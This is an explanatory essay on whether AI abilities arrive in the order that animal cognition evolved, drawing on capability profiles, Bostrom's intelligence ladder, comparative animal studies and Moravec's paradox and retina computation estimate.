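# Do AI capabilities arrive in the order in which animal cognition evolved?

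## What the question asks

Animals learned from reward, navigated and handled objects long before any spoke or did mathematics. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have pictured machines following the same order, reaching the level of a mouse, then an ape, then a person. AI may have gained its abilities in that order, in the opposite order, or in an order unrelated to evolution. The answer matters for predicting what AI will be able to do next.

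The AI record of late 2026 does not look much like the animal one. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the check a day later. The same month Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on simple questions of a kind that earlier models had got wrong, and traced about three-quarters of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception. In one question, the model sees a picture of a group of coffee mugs and has to count the mugs in front that have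 no steam rising from them. Models from several companies get this wrong, while people typically need about a minute for a picture question in this test.

### Models, agents and profiles

Claude and its competitors are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, which developers set by training. They first train the network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, including web pages, books and computer code. Then they train it on examples of good answers and reward it for solving problems whose solutions a computer can check. Most leading models now take in pictures as well as text, but none of this requires a body or any experience of moving one.

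An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, and run in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until the task is finished. This makes it harder to say whether an ability belongs to the model or to the whole system. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They concede that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. A tool can also make up for a missing ability, as when a system with a weak memory looks up documents. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls such cases "capability contortions". Anyone who wants to date the arrival of an ability has to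 decide whether to count them.

A capability profile lists a system's level on each of many abilities instead of averaging them into one score. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the advantage over an average score with the example of a high jumper. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. If we know only that she cleared 85% of her attempts, we can predict very little, because we don't know how high the bars were.

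Their own profiles cover six AI systems, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. They assembled 19,535 test items, had two language models rate how much each item demanded of various abilities, and sorted the abilities into eight groups. A statistical model then estimated the ability levels that best explained each system's passes and failures. All six profiles had much the same shape. Semantic memory (knowledge of facts) had the highest average level, 5.59 on a logarithmic scale, followed by social cognition and language at a little over 4. Object permanence, the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of sight, was lowest, at 0.29.

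Prunty and colleagues set the difficulty scale separately for each ability, so a 4 in language and a 4 in planning are not comparable. Of the eight estimates, the one for object permanence is the hardest to separate from the others. No people took the test, so the profiles show these systems' strengths and weaknesses but not how the systems compare with humans.

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with people by giving both the same tasks. They would test a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education and record what percentage of them the system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as perception, memory and reasoning. Their published examples cover only hypothetical systems, but the procedure gives "human level" a definite meaning for every ability. It also lets researchers identify a jagged profile, one that is far above human level on some abilities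 and far below it on others that people find no harder. For example, a system that outperformed 99% of adults at reasoning and 10% at perception would have a jagged profile.

Abilities are measured here against human performance, so the typical adult's profile is flat by construction. A human's profile would look rather jagged if it were measured against pigeons' abilities. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) mentions that pigeons have found their way home from more than 100 kilometres away.

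*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) reports that the term "jagged intelligence" is credited to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Some authors use it for unevenness within what looks like a single kind of task. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), for example, examines "pockets" of competence and "holes" of error, where a model answers one question correctly and then gets a very similar one confidently wrong. Such errors are a serious problem for users, but they have little bearing on evolution. The comparison with evolution depends on unevenness between abilities, because evolution produced different abilities at different times.

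### Intelligence as one ladder

A popular picture more or less assumes a flat profile, which would make the subject simpler. It places intelligence on a single scale, with insects near the bottom, then mice, apes and humans, and AI climbing from below. *Cognition is All You Need* (2024), for instance, places a proposed kind of AI on an "evolutionary ladder of intelligence" that starts with the instincts of insects.

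The best-known version is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, the point that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human. He concludes that AI will take much longer to get from mouse to human level than from an average human to Einstein. He described the sequence in a TED talk (transcript on Amara). After many years of hard work, AI might reach the level of a mouse, meaning that it could get around a cluttered environment as well as a mouse can. Chimpanzee level would take many more years, and village-idiot level more years still. Moments later, AI would surpass the theoretical physicist Ed Witten.

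Bostrom was interested in how fast AI might pass the top of the ladder, but his ladder also implies that AI will pass the lower rungs in order. That implication assumes a single scale, although he uses the mouse as a test of movement and Witten as a test of physics. If both tests measure the same quantity, nothing can pass Witten without having passed the mouse. If they measure separate abilities, a machine can do first-rate physics and still be unable to cross a cluttered room.

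The computer scientist Ernest Davis made the general objection soon after Bostrom's book came out. Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, points out that there is no useful measure of intelligence across animals, or even a definition, so nobody can say how far apart two species are on a single scale. He expected Bostrom to reply that the scale was only a simplification, and answered that without it Bostrom's case for a quick passage from human to superhuman intelligence is much weaker. Davis accepted that the gap between a mouse and a human is larger than the gap between an ordinary human and Einstein, but denied that this settles how long engineers will need to cross each one.

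If the ladder were real, a forecaster could predict AI progress by finding the current rung, working out the speed of the climb and extrapolating. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for general readers, assigns IQs of 10 to rats, 30 to chimpanzees, 60 to the village idiot, 100 to an average human and 200 to Einstein, with an emphatic warning that IQ does not work this way. In its illustration of slow progress, computers match rats in 2020, chimpanzees in 2035 and the village idiot in 2050.

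The ladder would also give warning of dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could do severe harm if people misused them or an AI used them on its own. One example is finding and exploiting flaws in software. No animal can do that, so it belongs near the top of the ladder. A government could wait for chimpanzee-level AI before taking precautions and, on the dates in the illustration, still have fifteen years before AI matched even the least able humans. If the ladder is wrong about the order, the government might be waiting for a stage that AI reaches only after it has gained the dangerous capability, or never reaches.

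### Three possible answers

The evolutionary order is the order in which cognitive abilities first appeared on the line of descent leading to humans. The order in which AI gains abilities could relate to it in three ways:

- AI follows the evolutionary order. Old abilities such as finding one's way come before young ones such as mathematics, and the ladder is right about the sequence even if it is wrong about the spacing.
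- AI reverses the evolutionary order, so that the youngest abilities come first and the oldest last. People who believe this usually cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines reached adult level on reasoning tests and board games before they matched a one-year-old at perception and movement.
- AI gains abilities in an order unrelated to the evolutionary one. Something else decides, perhaps the supply of training data or the amount of money companies spend, and the age of an ability is no guide to when AI will have it.

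A reversed order and an unrelated order are easy to confuse because both contradict the ladder, but they support quite different forecasts. Consider four abilities, from oldest to youngest: navigation, grasping by hand, language and mathematics. Suppose AI has only the last two. If the order is reversed, grasping comes next because it is the younger of the two missing abilities, and a forecaster can tell a warehouse company to expect good robot hands before robots that find their own way around. If the order is unrelated, the forecaster can't use evolution to predict which comes next and has to look at data, hardware and investment instead.

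The situation in the example fits both answers. If the four abilities arrived in random order, the two that evolved most recently would still be the first two to arrive in one case out of six. So AI being good at mathematics and bad at manual tasks is only weak evidence for a reversal.

A rank correlation gives a way of measuring how far two orders agree. One version, Kendall's tau, looks at every pair of abilities, counts the pairs that come in the same order in both lists (A) and the pairs that come in opposite orders (D), and computes

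tau = (A − D) / (A + D)

Tau is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and near 0 for unrelated ones. Four abilities make six pairs. If AI gains mathematics first, then language, then grasping, then finding its way, all six pairs disagree and tau is −1. If AI instead learns to find its way before it learns to grasp, one pair agrees and five disagree, so tau is −0.67. The correlation is still strongly negative, even though the forecaster who advised the warehouse company was wrong about the one prediction that mattered.

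In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes that if the reversal were dependable, we could see which capabilities might come next just by looking at how hard they are for people. He says we would then expect AI to automate scientific research before folding clothes. He does not think the paradox holds or has any predictive power. His version ranks tasks by how hard people find them, which is not quite the same as ranking them by evolutionary age. Spoken language, for example, is one of the youngest abilities in the human lineage, yet nearly every child picks it up without lessons.

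AI capabilities can also appear to arrive in reverse evolutionary order for reasons unrelated to evolutionary age. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) proposes that models have jagged profiles because they are unreliable at abilities that leave few traces in their training data. This is not established, but if it is even partly right, the abilities that AI lacks will often be evolutionarily old ones, because people have written a great deal about mathematics and seldom describe how they pick up a cup. The reversal would then last only as long as the gap in the data. A company might close that gap by recording millions of hours of hands at work, and a forecaster who relied on evolutionary age would not predict the change.

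### Order of arrival and profile at a date

All three answers are about the order in which abilities arrive over time. People mostly notice how strong one model's various abilities are at one date. That profile doesn't establish the order, because the strongest abilities did not necessarily come first and the weakest may not come last.

The strengths of AI at one time don't reliably show the order in which its abilities arrived, because an ability can arrive first, improve slowly and be overtaken. Vision is an example. Narayanan dates the breakthrough in object recognition to 2012 or 2013, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, sharply improved machine performance. That was more than a decade before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Yet the errors that Kelly and colleagues found in 2026 were mostly visual. Someone who had only the 2026 profile would conclude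 that mathematics came early and vision late, even though at least one important part of vision came early.

"Vision" is also too broad a label. Naming the main object in a photograph and counting mugs that partly hide one another are different tasks, and AI can manage one years before the other. Saying that an ability has arrived requires fixing the task and the level of performance beforehand, and deciding whose performance counts. An order of arrival describes the whole field, unlike a profile, which describes a single system. An ability therefore arrives when any system first reaches the chosen level, even if that system can do nothing else.

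Comparing profiles of several models gives better evidence of an order, because it shows which abilities have changed. Prunty and colleagues found that knowledge and language differed relatively little among the six systems. The widest gap was in planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of the six, scored 4.25 and the next best system scored 2.37. Object permanence was among the weakest abilities even in the strongest systems. The six systems differ in size as well as age, so the comparison doesn't cleanly show progress over time. But in the weaker systems, planning and object permanence were both near the bottom of the profile, and nothing in those profiles indicated which would improve first.

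## What an evolutionary order of animal cognition could be

To measure how closely the order of AI capabilities matches the evolutionary order, a forecaster needs to know when each ability evolved. The ladder doesn't provide these dates because it ranks living species.

### Why living species do not form a ladder

In "Scala Naturae" (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that many comparative psychologists, who study behaviour and mind across species, still ranked animals from low to high a century after Darwin. This ranking, called the scala naturae or ladder of nature, goes back to Aristotle. Dewey (2007), in an online textbook, illustrates the problem with the series rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, or humans from chimpanzees, but the series suggests that a slightly cleverer rat would think like a cat, and a clever enough monkey like a dull human.

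Rats and humans share an ancestor that was neither a rat nor a human, and both lines have been evolving for the same length of time since they split. If a monkey passes a test that a rat fails, the monkey's ancestors may have gained the ability after their line split from the rat's, the rat's ancestors may have lost it, or the test may just be easier for an animal with hands.

Even a correct evolutionary tree can look like a ladder. In *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, Cisek (2019) draws a tree of the human lineage in which the living species along one edge seem to rise towards us. He warns that he arranged the branches that way only to leave room for labels. His later *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates* adds that anyone could draw such a tree with a different species at the top. *Selection shapes diverse animal minds* describes the human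 path as one of many millions, and suggests that the idea of a ladder persists because the study of animal minds grew out of psychology, which mainly studies people.

Greenberg, a psychologist, replied to Campbell and Hodos by defending a modified scala naturae made up of levels of organisation. He argued that evolution does bring improvement, and that growing complexity is the sign of it. Complexity may well have grown along some lines of descent. That would justify comparing an ancestor with its descendants, but it wouldn't justify ranking today's rats, cats and monkeys in a single order.

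### Old, common and heavily selected

People who call an ability "old" may be ordering abilities in any of three ways. They may mean that it appeared early on the line of descent leading to humans. They may mean that many living species have it, which suggests that it is old but doesn't establish it. Or they may mean that for millions of years, natural selection strongly favored animals that were better at it.

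Learning new sounds by imitation shows how much these can differ. The ability evolved recently on the human line. Bennett (2021), in *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?*, reports that monkeys' calls come from evolutionarily old structures deep in the brain. Damage to the parts of a monkey's cortex that correspond to human language areas leaves its calls intact, whereas in people the cortex controls voluntary speech directly. Yet learning sounds is common among living animals, since thousands of species of songbird learn their songs by listening. Selection has acted on the ability for tens of millions of years in those birds and for at most a few million in humans. Selection may still have been strong in humans, because a child who couldn't learn to speak would have had trouble with almost everything else.

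An early date doesn't guarantee heavy selection either. Smell is about as old as the brain, yet the brain regions that handle it shrank in both apes and Old World monkeys. This matters for Moravec's paradox because the usual explanation, that older skills are harder to build, relies on the amount of selection, not just the date. The date of first appearance is the easiest of the three to estimate, but it still has to be inferred.

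### How to date an ability

Fossils preserve the shape of an animal's skull but little evidence of what the animal could do. Max Bennett, an AI entrepreneur who also publishes on the evolution of the brain, therefore works mainly from living species. For example, to argue that an ability appeared in the first mammals, he looks for three kinds of evidence. Different kinds of mammals should have the ability and produce it with corresponding brain structures. Animals that branched off earlier should lack it or produce it differently. And it should have been useful to the first mammals, given how they probably lived.

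The problem is convergent evolution, in which lineages separately evolve a similar ability that their common ancestor lacked. Birds and bats both fly with modified front legs, but their last common ancestor had no wings. We can infer this even without fossils, because most of their relatives have no wings, and gaining wings twice takes fewer changes than losing them in all those other lineages. Bennett applies the same reasoning to minds, but it works less well there because we can easily see whether a lizard has wings, while finding out whether it can plan takes a difficult experiment that perhaps nobody has done.

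Cisek's method, "phylogenetic refinement", begins with the simplest behaviour of a remote ancestor and adds changes in the order they happened. In an early many-celled animal, hunger set off random movement, which tended to bring the animal to richer water and so end its hunger. Its descendants gained an escape circuit, which made them swim away when a shadow fell on a patch of light-sensitive cells. Early vertebrates added a circuit for approaching things. An animal can flee two threats at once by averaging the two escape directions, but if it averages the directions of two pieces of food, it misses both, so one response has to suppress the other. Cisek finds the wiring for this in the midbrain of the lamprey, a jawless fish whose ancestors split from ours about 520 million years ago.

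In a history of this kind, "decision-making" grows out of the control of movement rather than arriving as a separate part. Cisek thinks that many textbook categories, including cognition itself, come from philosophy and fit the brain badly. Bennett draws on Cisek's idea but still organises his history as a list of abilities. If Cisek is right about the categories, an ability such as planning may have no precise beginning, and a date for it can only mark the first form we would recognise.

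### The sequence on the human line

Bennett (2023), in *A brief history of intelligence*, condenses the history into five breakthroughs: steering, reinforcement learning, simulation, "mentalizing" (modelling minds) and language. His earlier paper divides things more finely and places spatial maps separately. Together with fossil dates, the two give roughly this sequence:

| Ability | First appearance on the human line | Approximate date |
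|---|---|---|
| Learning from reward and punishment | First worm-like animals with brains | 600 million years ago |
| Spatial maps | Early vertebrates | More than 500 million years ago |
| Mental simulation | Early mammals | 150 million years ago |
| Modelling other minds | Early primates | 66 million years ago or later |
| Language | Early humans | Within the last few million years |

**Learning from reward and punishment.** Worms, snails, insects and vertebrates all learn to connect a signal with food or harm, and they share some specific quirks. In blocking, for example, an animal that already knows that a light predicts a shock learns little about a tone that the experimenter adds to the light. Flatworms, honeybees, rats and people all show blocking. Their nerve cells also use much the same chemistry to learn. Attempts to train jellyfish and sea anemones, which branched off before the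 first worms, had nearly all failed when Bennett reviewed them. But in 2023, Botton-Amiot and colleagues reported success with a sea anemone, and Bielecki and colleagues with a box jellyfish. Either this kind of learning is older than Bennett thought or it evolved more than once.

The book's second breakthrough is reinforcement learning, a more powerful form of learning that Bennett dates to early vertebrates. It allows an animal to learn from something not happening. Suppose a light always comes before a shock, and an animal can prevent the shock by moving to the other side of the cage, although the light stays on. Fish, mice and dogs learn to move. In the tests that Bennett reviews, crabs, ants and honeybees learn this kind of response only if it also switches off the light.

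**Spatial maps.** An animal with a map can work out a route it has never taken. Fish that have explored a maze with no rewards in it can take the correct path at the first attempt when they later see a goal. In goldfish and turtles, damage to one region of the forebrain destroys this sort of learning but leaves the animals able to follow cues. Damage to the corresponding region in mammals, the hippocampus, has the same effect. Ants seem to navigate without a map. If an ant has learned one path out of the nest and another path back, and an experimenter puts it on the outward path when it wants to go home, it gets lost, even though it could reach the nest by following that path in reverse.

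**Mental simulation.** A rat at a fork in a maze sometimes stops and looks one way and then the other. Certain cells in its hippocampus normally fire when the rat is at particular places. During the pause, the cells for one route fire in sequence and then the cells for the other, as if the rat were trying out both routes in its head. Rats also seem to learn from what they might have done. After missing a better meal because they refused to wait for it, they look back at the place they skipped and tend to wait longer next time. Bennett calls this step tentative because he found no published attempt to test for either behaviour outside mammals, so other animals, such as lizards, might also simulate their options.

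**Modelling other minds.** Macaques, chimpanzees and orangutans have passed tests of whether they understand that someone else holds a false belief. In another test, apes that had tried on opaque and see-through goggles worked out which people wearing them could see. Most studies of other mammals, such as pigs and dogs, have found no such understanding, and psychologists still disagree about whether any animal besides humans really has it. Bennett's dating of the ability to the first primates is also open to question, because the false-belief results support a date only as early as the last common ancestor of macaques and apes, which lived much later. Casts of the oldest primate skulls show small brains with little neocortex, the layered outer part of the mammalian brain, which doesn't fit well with Bennett's description of early primates as political schemers.

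**Language.** Researchers who tried to teach apes sign language reported some success. Later analysis found that the apes mostly produced prompted signs to get rewards, without grammar, though the results with bonobos are still disputed. Human brains have a greatly enlarged bundle of fibres between the two main language areas, including a connection that monkeys and apes lack. There is no good date for the first speech. Bennett supposes that language emerged at around the same time as music and mentions musical instruments more than 50,000 years old, but this is weak evidence.

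Mathematics is not on Bennett's list. Fish, crows and pigeons can all tell quantities apart to some extent, so a sense of number may be very old or may have evolved repeatedly. Written mathematics is only a few thousand years old, and people with much the same brains lived without it for far longer. It comes last in any evolutionary order, but it arrived through teaching and writing rather than through any known change to the brain.

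### Crows, octopuses and bees

The sequence looks less secure outside the human line. New Caledonian crows make hooked tools for catching insects, as Pothos and Widdows mention. Many members of the crow family also hide food and come back for it later, and jays remember what they hid, where and how long ago. Bennett gives little weight to this kind of memory because fish show it too. He prefers to ask an animal an unexpected question about its own past. For example, a rat learns to give one response if it has recently eaten and another if it hasn't, and then gets the question in the middle of doing something else, when it had no reason to prepare an answer. Both rats and pigeons can do this.

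There is also some evidence that birds plan for needs they don't yet feel and that ravens take account of what a rival can see. Birds may therefore have most of the abilities the table assigns to mammals and primates. Bennett argues that birds evolved these abilities separately. The mammalian neocortex has six layers, while the corresponding part of a bird's brain consists of clusters of cells. Nobody has reported such abilities in turtles or lizards, which would probably have them if birds and mammals had inherited them from a shared ancestor. But he admits that hardly anyone has tested these reptiles. If a lizard answered an unexpected question about its past, we would most naturally conclude that this kind of memory is twice as old as the table suggests.

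Octopuses are even more distantly related to humans. The last ancestor the two share was probably a small worm that lived around 600 million years ago. Yet octopuses can learn to open jars, and their close relatives, cuttlefish, pass the unexpected-question test without anything that corresponds to a neocortex.

Bees are harder to place because their abilities are uneven. They can learn a complicated maze by turning left at one colour and right at another. In one experiment they learned to push a cap in the middle of a plate to reach the food underneath. When the experimenters put a different cap over the food and moved the old one to the edge, the bees went to the old cap, so they had learned the object rather than the place. They also couldn't tell a gap of 15 seconds from one of two minutes. Yet honeybees dance to tell other bees about food that is out of sight, and Bennett connects the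 ability to refer to absent things with language in the human line. Bees have a rigid version of one of the most recent human abilities but apparently lack spatial maps, which the human line has had for 500 million years. Some researchers think bees and other invertebrates do have such maps, and the question is still debated.

This evidence shows that other lineages reached similar abilities by different routes and perhaps in a different order. It doesn't refute the sequence on the human line, which concerns only one set of ancestors, but it does make Bennett's dates less certain, because the more often an ability has evolved separately, the less we can infer from finding it in two related species. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* questions whether distant lineages evolved the same general abilities at all. If a crow's planning and an ape's planning are different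 processes that happen to earn similar scores, then "planning" refers to two abilities with separate evolutionary histories.

### Self-control in 36 species

One way to get beyond scattered examples is to give many species the same test, as Evan MacLean and colleagues did with 567 animals from 36 species in "The evolution of self-control" (2014). Beran (2015), in *The comparative science of “self-control”*, describes their two tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal first learned to take food out of an opaque tube through the open ends. The experimenters then swapped in a transparent tube. The animal failed if it reached straight for the visible food and hit the wall, and passed if it went round to the end. In the A-not-B task, the animal repeatedly found food in one place and then watched someone move it to another. Searching the old place counted as an error.

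Great apes did best on the cylinder task. Across all the species, absolute brain size was the strongest predictor of success. Brain size relative to the body mattered only among primates. A varied diet went with better scores, and social group size made little difference. These measurements appear at first to support the ladder.

However, 23 of the 36 species were primates and only seven were birds. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, repeated the cylinder task with five ravens, ten New Caledonian crows and ten jackdaws, giving each bird ten trials. They set the results beside MacLean's:

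| Species | Success on the cylinder task | Brain volume (cm³) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 100% | 368.4 |
| Raven | 100% | 14.5 |
| Jackdaw | 97% | 5.2 |
| Coyote | 95% | 85.2 |
| Gorilla | 94.4% | 490.4 |
| New Caledonian crow | 92% | 7.3 |
| Rhesus macaque | 80% | 89.0 |
| Gray wolf | 77.3% | 127.1 |
| Western scrub jay | 76.7% | 2.9 |

The jackdaws did slightly better than the gorillas, although jackdaw brains are more than ninety times smaller. Coyotes did much better than wolves, their bigger-brained close relatives. But larger-brained birds did better than smaller-brained ones, so brain size may predict performance within a group of related animals even though it doesn't between groups.

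It is also unclear what the tasks measure. Beran and Kabadayi's group both deny that either task tests self-control in the usual sense of turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. The cylinder task only requires an animal to hold back a useless movement, and an animal that has never encountered a transparent surface may fail for lack of experience. Four of MacLean's bird species improved over their ten trials, which suggests that they were learning about the cylinder. The link with diet may not be general either. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals* cites a study in which the pheasants that did badly on such tests had more varied diets.

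On the A-not-B task, by contrast, monkeys and apes were the only group to score above chance, according to *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals*, which reanalyses MacLean's data. Kabadayi and colleagues had already criticised MacLean's A-not-B test because each animal had a single trial and nine species could not take it. Still, the A-not-B results would date this ability to the ancestors of monkeys and apes, while the cylinder results suggest either a much earlier date or several separate origins. The choice of task can change the estimated date of an ability by tens or even hundreds of millions of years.

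### Macphail's hypothesis

In 1985 the psychologist Euan Macphail took such doubts to their extreme by proposing that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all, either in the kinds of mechanism they have or in how well those mechanisms work. He argued that when one species passes a test and another fails, the cause may be a "contextual variable", such as eyesight, dexterity or how much the animal wants the food. A bird's unfamiliarity with transparent tubes would be a good example. He thought that all vertebrates learn mainly by forming associations, and that humans differ from the rest because only they have language.

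If Macphail was right, fish, rats and monkeys have the same general intelligence in different bodies, and the only large steps on the human line since the first vertebrates were changes in senses and limbs, followed by language. A forecaster would then have very little evolutionary order to compare with the order in which AI capabilities arrived.

Most of Macphail's colleagues rejected the idea, and one pair of critics called it "merely the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* (Colombo, Scarf and Zentall, 2021) introduces a collection of papers that revisits the hypothesis after more than thirty years of new experiments. But nearly all the contributors agreed with Macphail that species do not differ in the kinds of ability they have. Most thought, unlike him, that some species learn faster or use an ability more flexibly. A few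 doubted even his exception for humans. One contributor, Michael Corballis, treats language as a combination of several abilities, many of which other animals have to some extent.

Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, also dispute Macphail's main point. They argue from experiments on birds that species do differ in intelligence and that animals do more than form associations. *Arthropod Intelligence?* cites a finding that counts against Macphail, that monkeys and apes learn certain sorting rules faster when they can concentrate on one feature of a picture, while pigeons do not. But Macphail could answer that the pictures didn't suit pigeons. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* concedes that it may be impossible to prove him wrong, since nobody can be sure of having removed every contextual variable. That makes his hypothesis more useful as a warning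 about weak experiments than as a description of animal minds. The warning matters most for mental simulation and the modelling of other minds, where the evidence that other animals lack the ability is weakest.

### Sequence and dependence

Even if the table is right in every detail, it gives only the order in which abilities evolved, which doesn't show that the later ones need the earlier ones. Bennett, in *What Brains of the Past Teach Us About the AI of the Future*, says that each breakthrough rested on the ones before it, and compares this with fins that became feet and feet that became wings. The comparison can also be used against a strong reading of his claim. Birds needed legs before they could have wings, because a bird's wing is a modified leg, but insects fly with wings that were never legs.

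Some abilities probably depend on others. An animal can only notice that an expected shock has not come if it predicted when the shock was due, so learning from missing events requires some sense of time. Honeybees fail tests of both. This dependence follows from the task itself, so it should hold for any learner, biological or artificial. In other cases, the later ability used what had already evolved but didn't strictly need it. Mammals rely on the neocortex to remember past events, but cuttlefish show that such memory is possible without one. Some abilities that are next to each other in the sequence may be related only by when they evolved.

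Cisek gives a reason to expect new abilities in animals to depend heavily on older ones, in a way that would not carry over to machines. Evolution can only modify an animal that already works, and the change must not disrupt the later growth of the embryo. A new ability therefore has to build on the old ones, even where a fresh design would have done without them. An engineer starts with a problem and can choose any mechanism that solves it.

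When his book came out in 2023, Bennett wrote that AI already had the earliest breakthroughs, steering and reinforcement learning, and the latest, language, but had skipped the middle ones, which came with mammals and primates. If so, a system can have language without simulation or the modelling of other minds, and language does not strictly require them, even though it followed them in our ancestors. Someone who thinks language does depend on them could reply that language models learned from text written by people who had all the earlier abilities, and so may reproduce the results of those abilities or have acquired some of them.

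## Moravec's paradox and the argument from evolutionary age

The best-known argument that how long ago an ability evolved affects when machines will have it comes from Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he made the observation now called Moravec's paradox, that it was fairly easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. His explanation was that natural selection has made us extremely good at seeing and moving because animals have been doing both for hundreds of millions of years, while we still reason badly because humans have only been doing it for a short time. The observation could be right even if the explanation is wrong, so each needs its own evidence.

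### Calculus before building blocks

The observation came from experience in the first AI laboratories. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, recalls in *Uncommon Sense* that one program solved hard problems in mathematical logic in 1956 and another solved college-level calculus problems in 1961. Robots could not stack children's blocks into simple towers until the 1970s.

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) compares early reasoning programs with the first programs that researchers connected to cameras and mechanical arms. The reasoning programs worked about as well and as fast as first-year college students. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at the level of the world's top 100 players, as long as someone typed in the moves. A robot that could find and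 move the pieces on an ordinary board would still have been complicated and unreliable.

Minsky had helped to build one of the block-stacking robots. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind* (1986), he writes that it needed programs to find the edges of the blocks, recognise its own hand and confirm by touch that a block was where the camera had shown it. The robot also had to avoid taking blocks from the tower it was building, which few adults would think to mention to a child. Minsky concluded that "we're least aware of what our minds do best."

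This helps explain why the robots' failures surprised people. We tend to judge how hard a task is by the effort we notice, and we notice effort in calculus but not in picking up a block. But lack of effort is not a reliable sign of evolutionary age, since a practised reader takes in a page without apparent effort and writing is only a few thousand years old. Minsky's point makes the paradox less puzzling, but engineers can't use it to predict which effortless skills will be hard to build.

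### From long selection to late machines

Moravec's evolutionary explanation is meant to do that. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection has worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and on abstract thought for perhaps less than 100,000.
2. Selection over such a long time produces highly efficient machinery.
3. Engineers can match highly efficient machinery only at great cost.
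4. Therefore machines will gain the old skills later than the new ones.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the brain contain "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world". That figure is too high, since the first animals with brains lived around 600 million years ago, but abstract thought is much more recent on either figure.

The inference from long selection to efficient machinery is weaker. Selection on an old ability can weaken, as it seems to have done with smell in apes. Even strong selection may produce a good design early and improve it little afterward. Efficient machinery also isn't necessarily hard to match, because engineers can use a different mechanism. Aircraft, for example, carry far more than any bird without copying a bird's wing.

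Moravec expected robots to gain skills in roughly the order that animals did, from reptile to mammal to primate, while ordinary computers kept getting better at reasoning. So he expected machines to reason well before they had good sensorimotor skills (perceiving the physical world and moving in it), which reverses the evolutionary order, but he expected the sensorimotor skills themselves to arrive in evolutionary order. His paradox therefore supports a comparison between two large groups of abilities, and gives no reason to expect, for example, that robots will grasp objects before they can find their way around.

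### The retina calculation

Moravec also tried to estimate how much computing power it would take to match the evolutionarily old parts of the brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls trying in the early 1970s to get a computer to judge depth from pairs of images and finding it hopelessly slow. His adviser John McCarthy, another founder of AI, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec set out to show that McCarthy was wrong.

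He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs already did something similar. He set out the steps in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998), a preview of a later book. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each one signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes

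100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second.

In 1991 only a leading supercomputer, the Cray 2, could do a billion operations a second. The computers in AI laboratories had stayed at about a million for decades, which made them a thousand times too slow to replace even the retina. Moravec then scaled the retina figure up to the whole brain by counting nerve cells, and got ten trillion operations a second. Because nerve cells in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, he switched to scaling by volume in the 1990s and raised the estimate to 100 trillion.

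If these figures were even roughly right, better theory alone could not have produced a robot with human sight in 1970. Moravec also compared them with arithmetic to support the evolutionary explanation. In the nineteenth century William Shanks spent several years calculating 707 digits of pi by hand, and a mistake spoiled everything after the 527th. In 1989 a computer produced more than a billion digits. By Moravec's reckoning, an average computer in 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Because the brain uses the same kind of cells for all of these tasks, the trillionfold difference between arithmetic and perception suggests that its organisation suits perception vastly better than arithmetic.

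The retina figure itself is probably too low. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, points out that the retina does much more than detect edges and motion. It also anticipates where a moving object will be and adjusts to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output suggest 10 to 100 trillion operations a second for the retina alone, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers and thinks the networks may be wasteful. He thinks 1,000 trillion operations a second would, more likely than not, be enough for the whole brain, given the right software.

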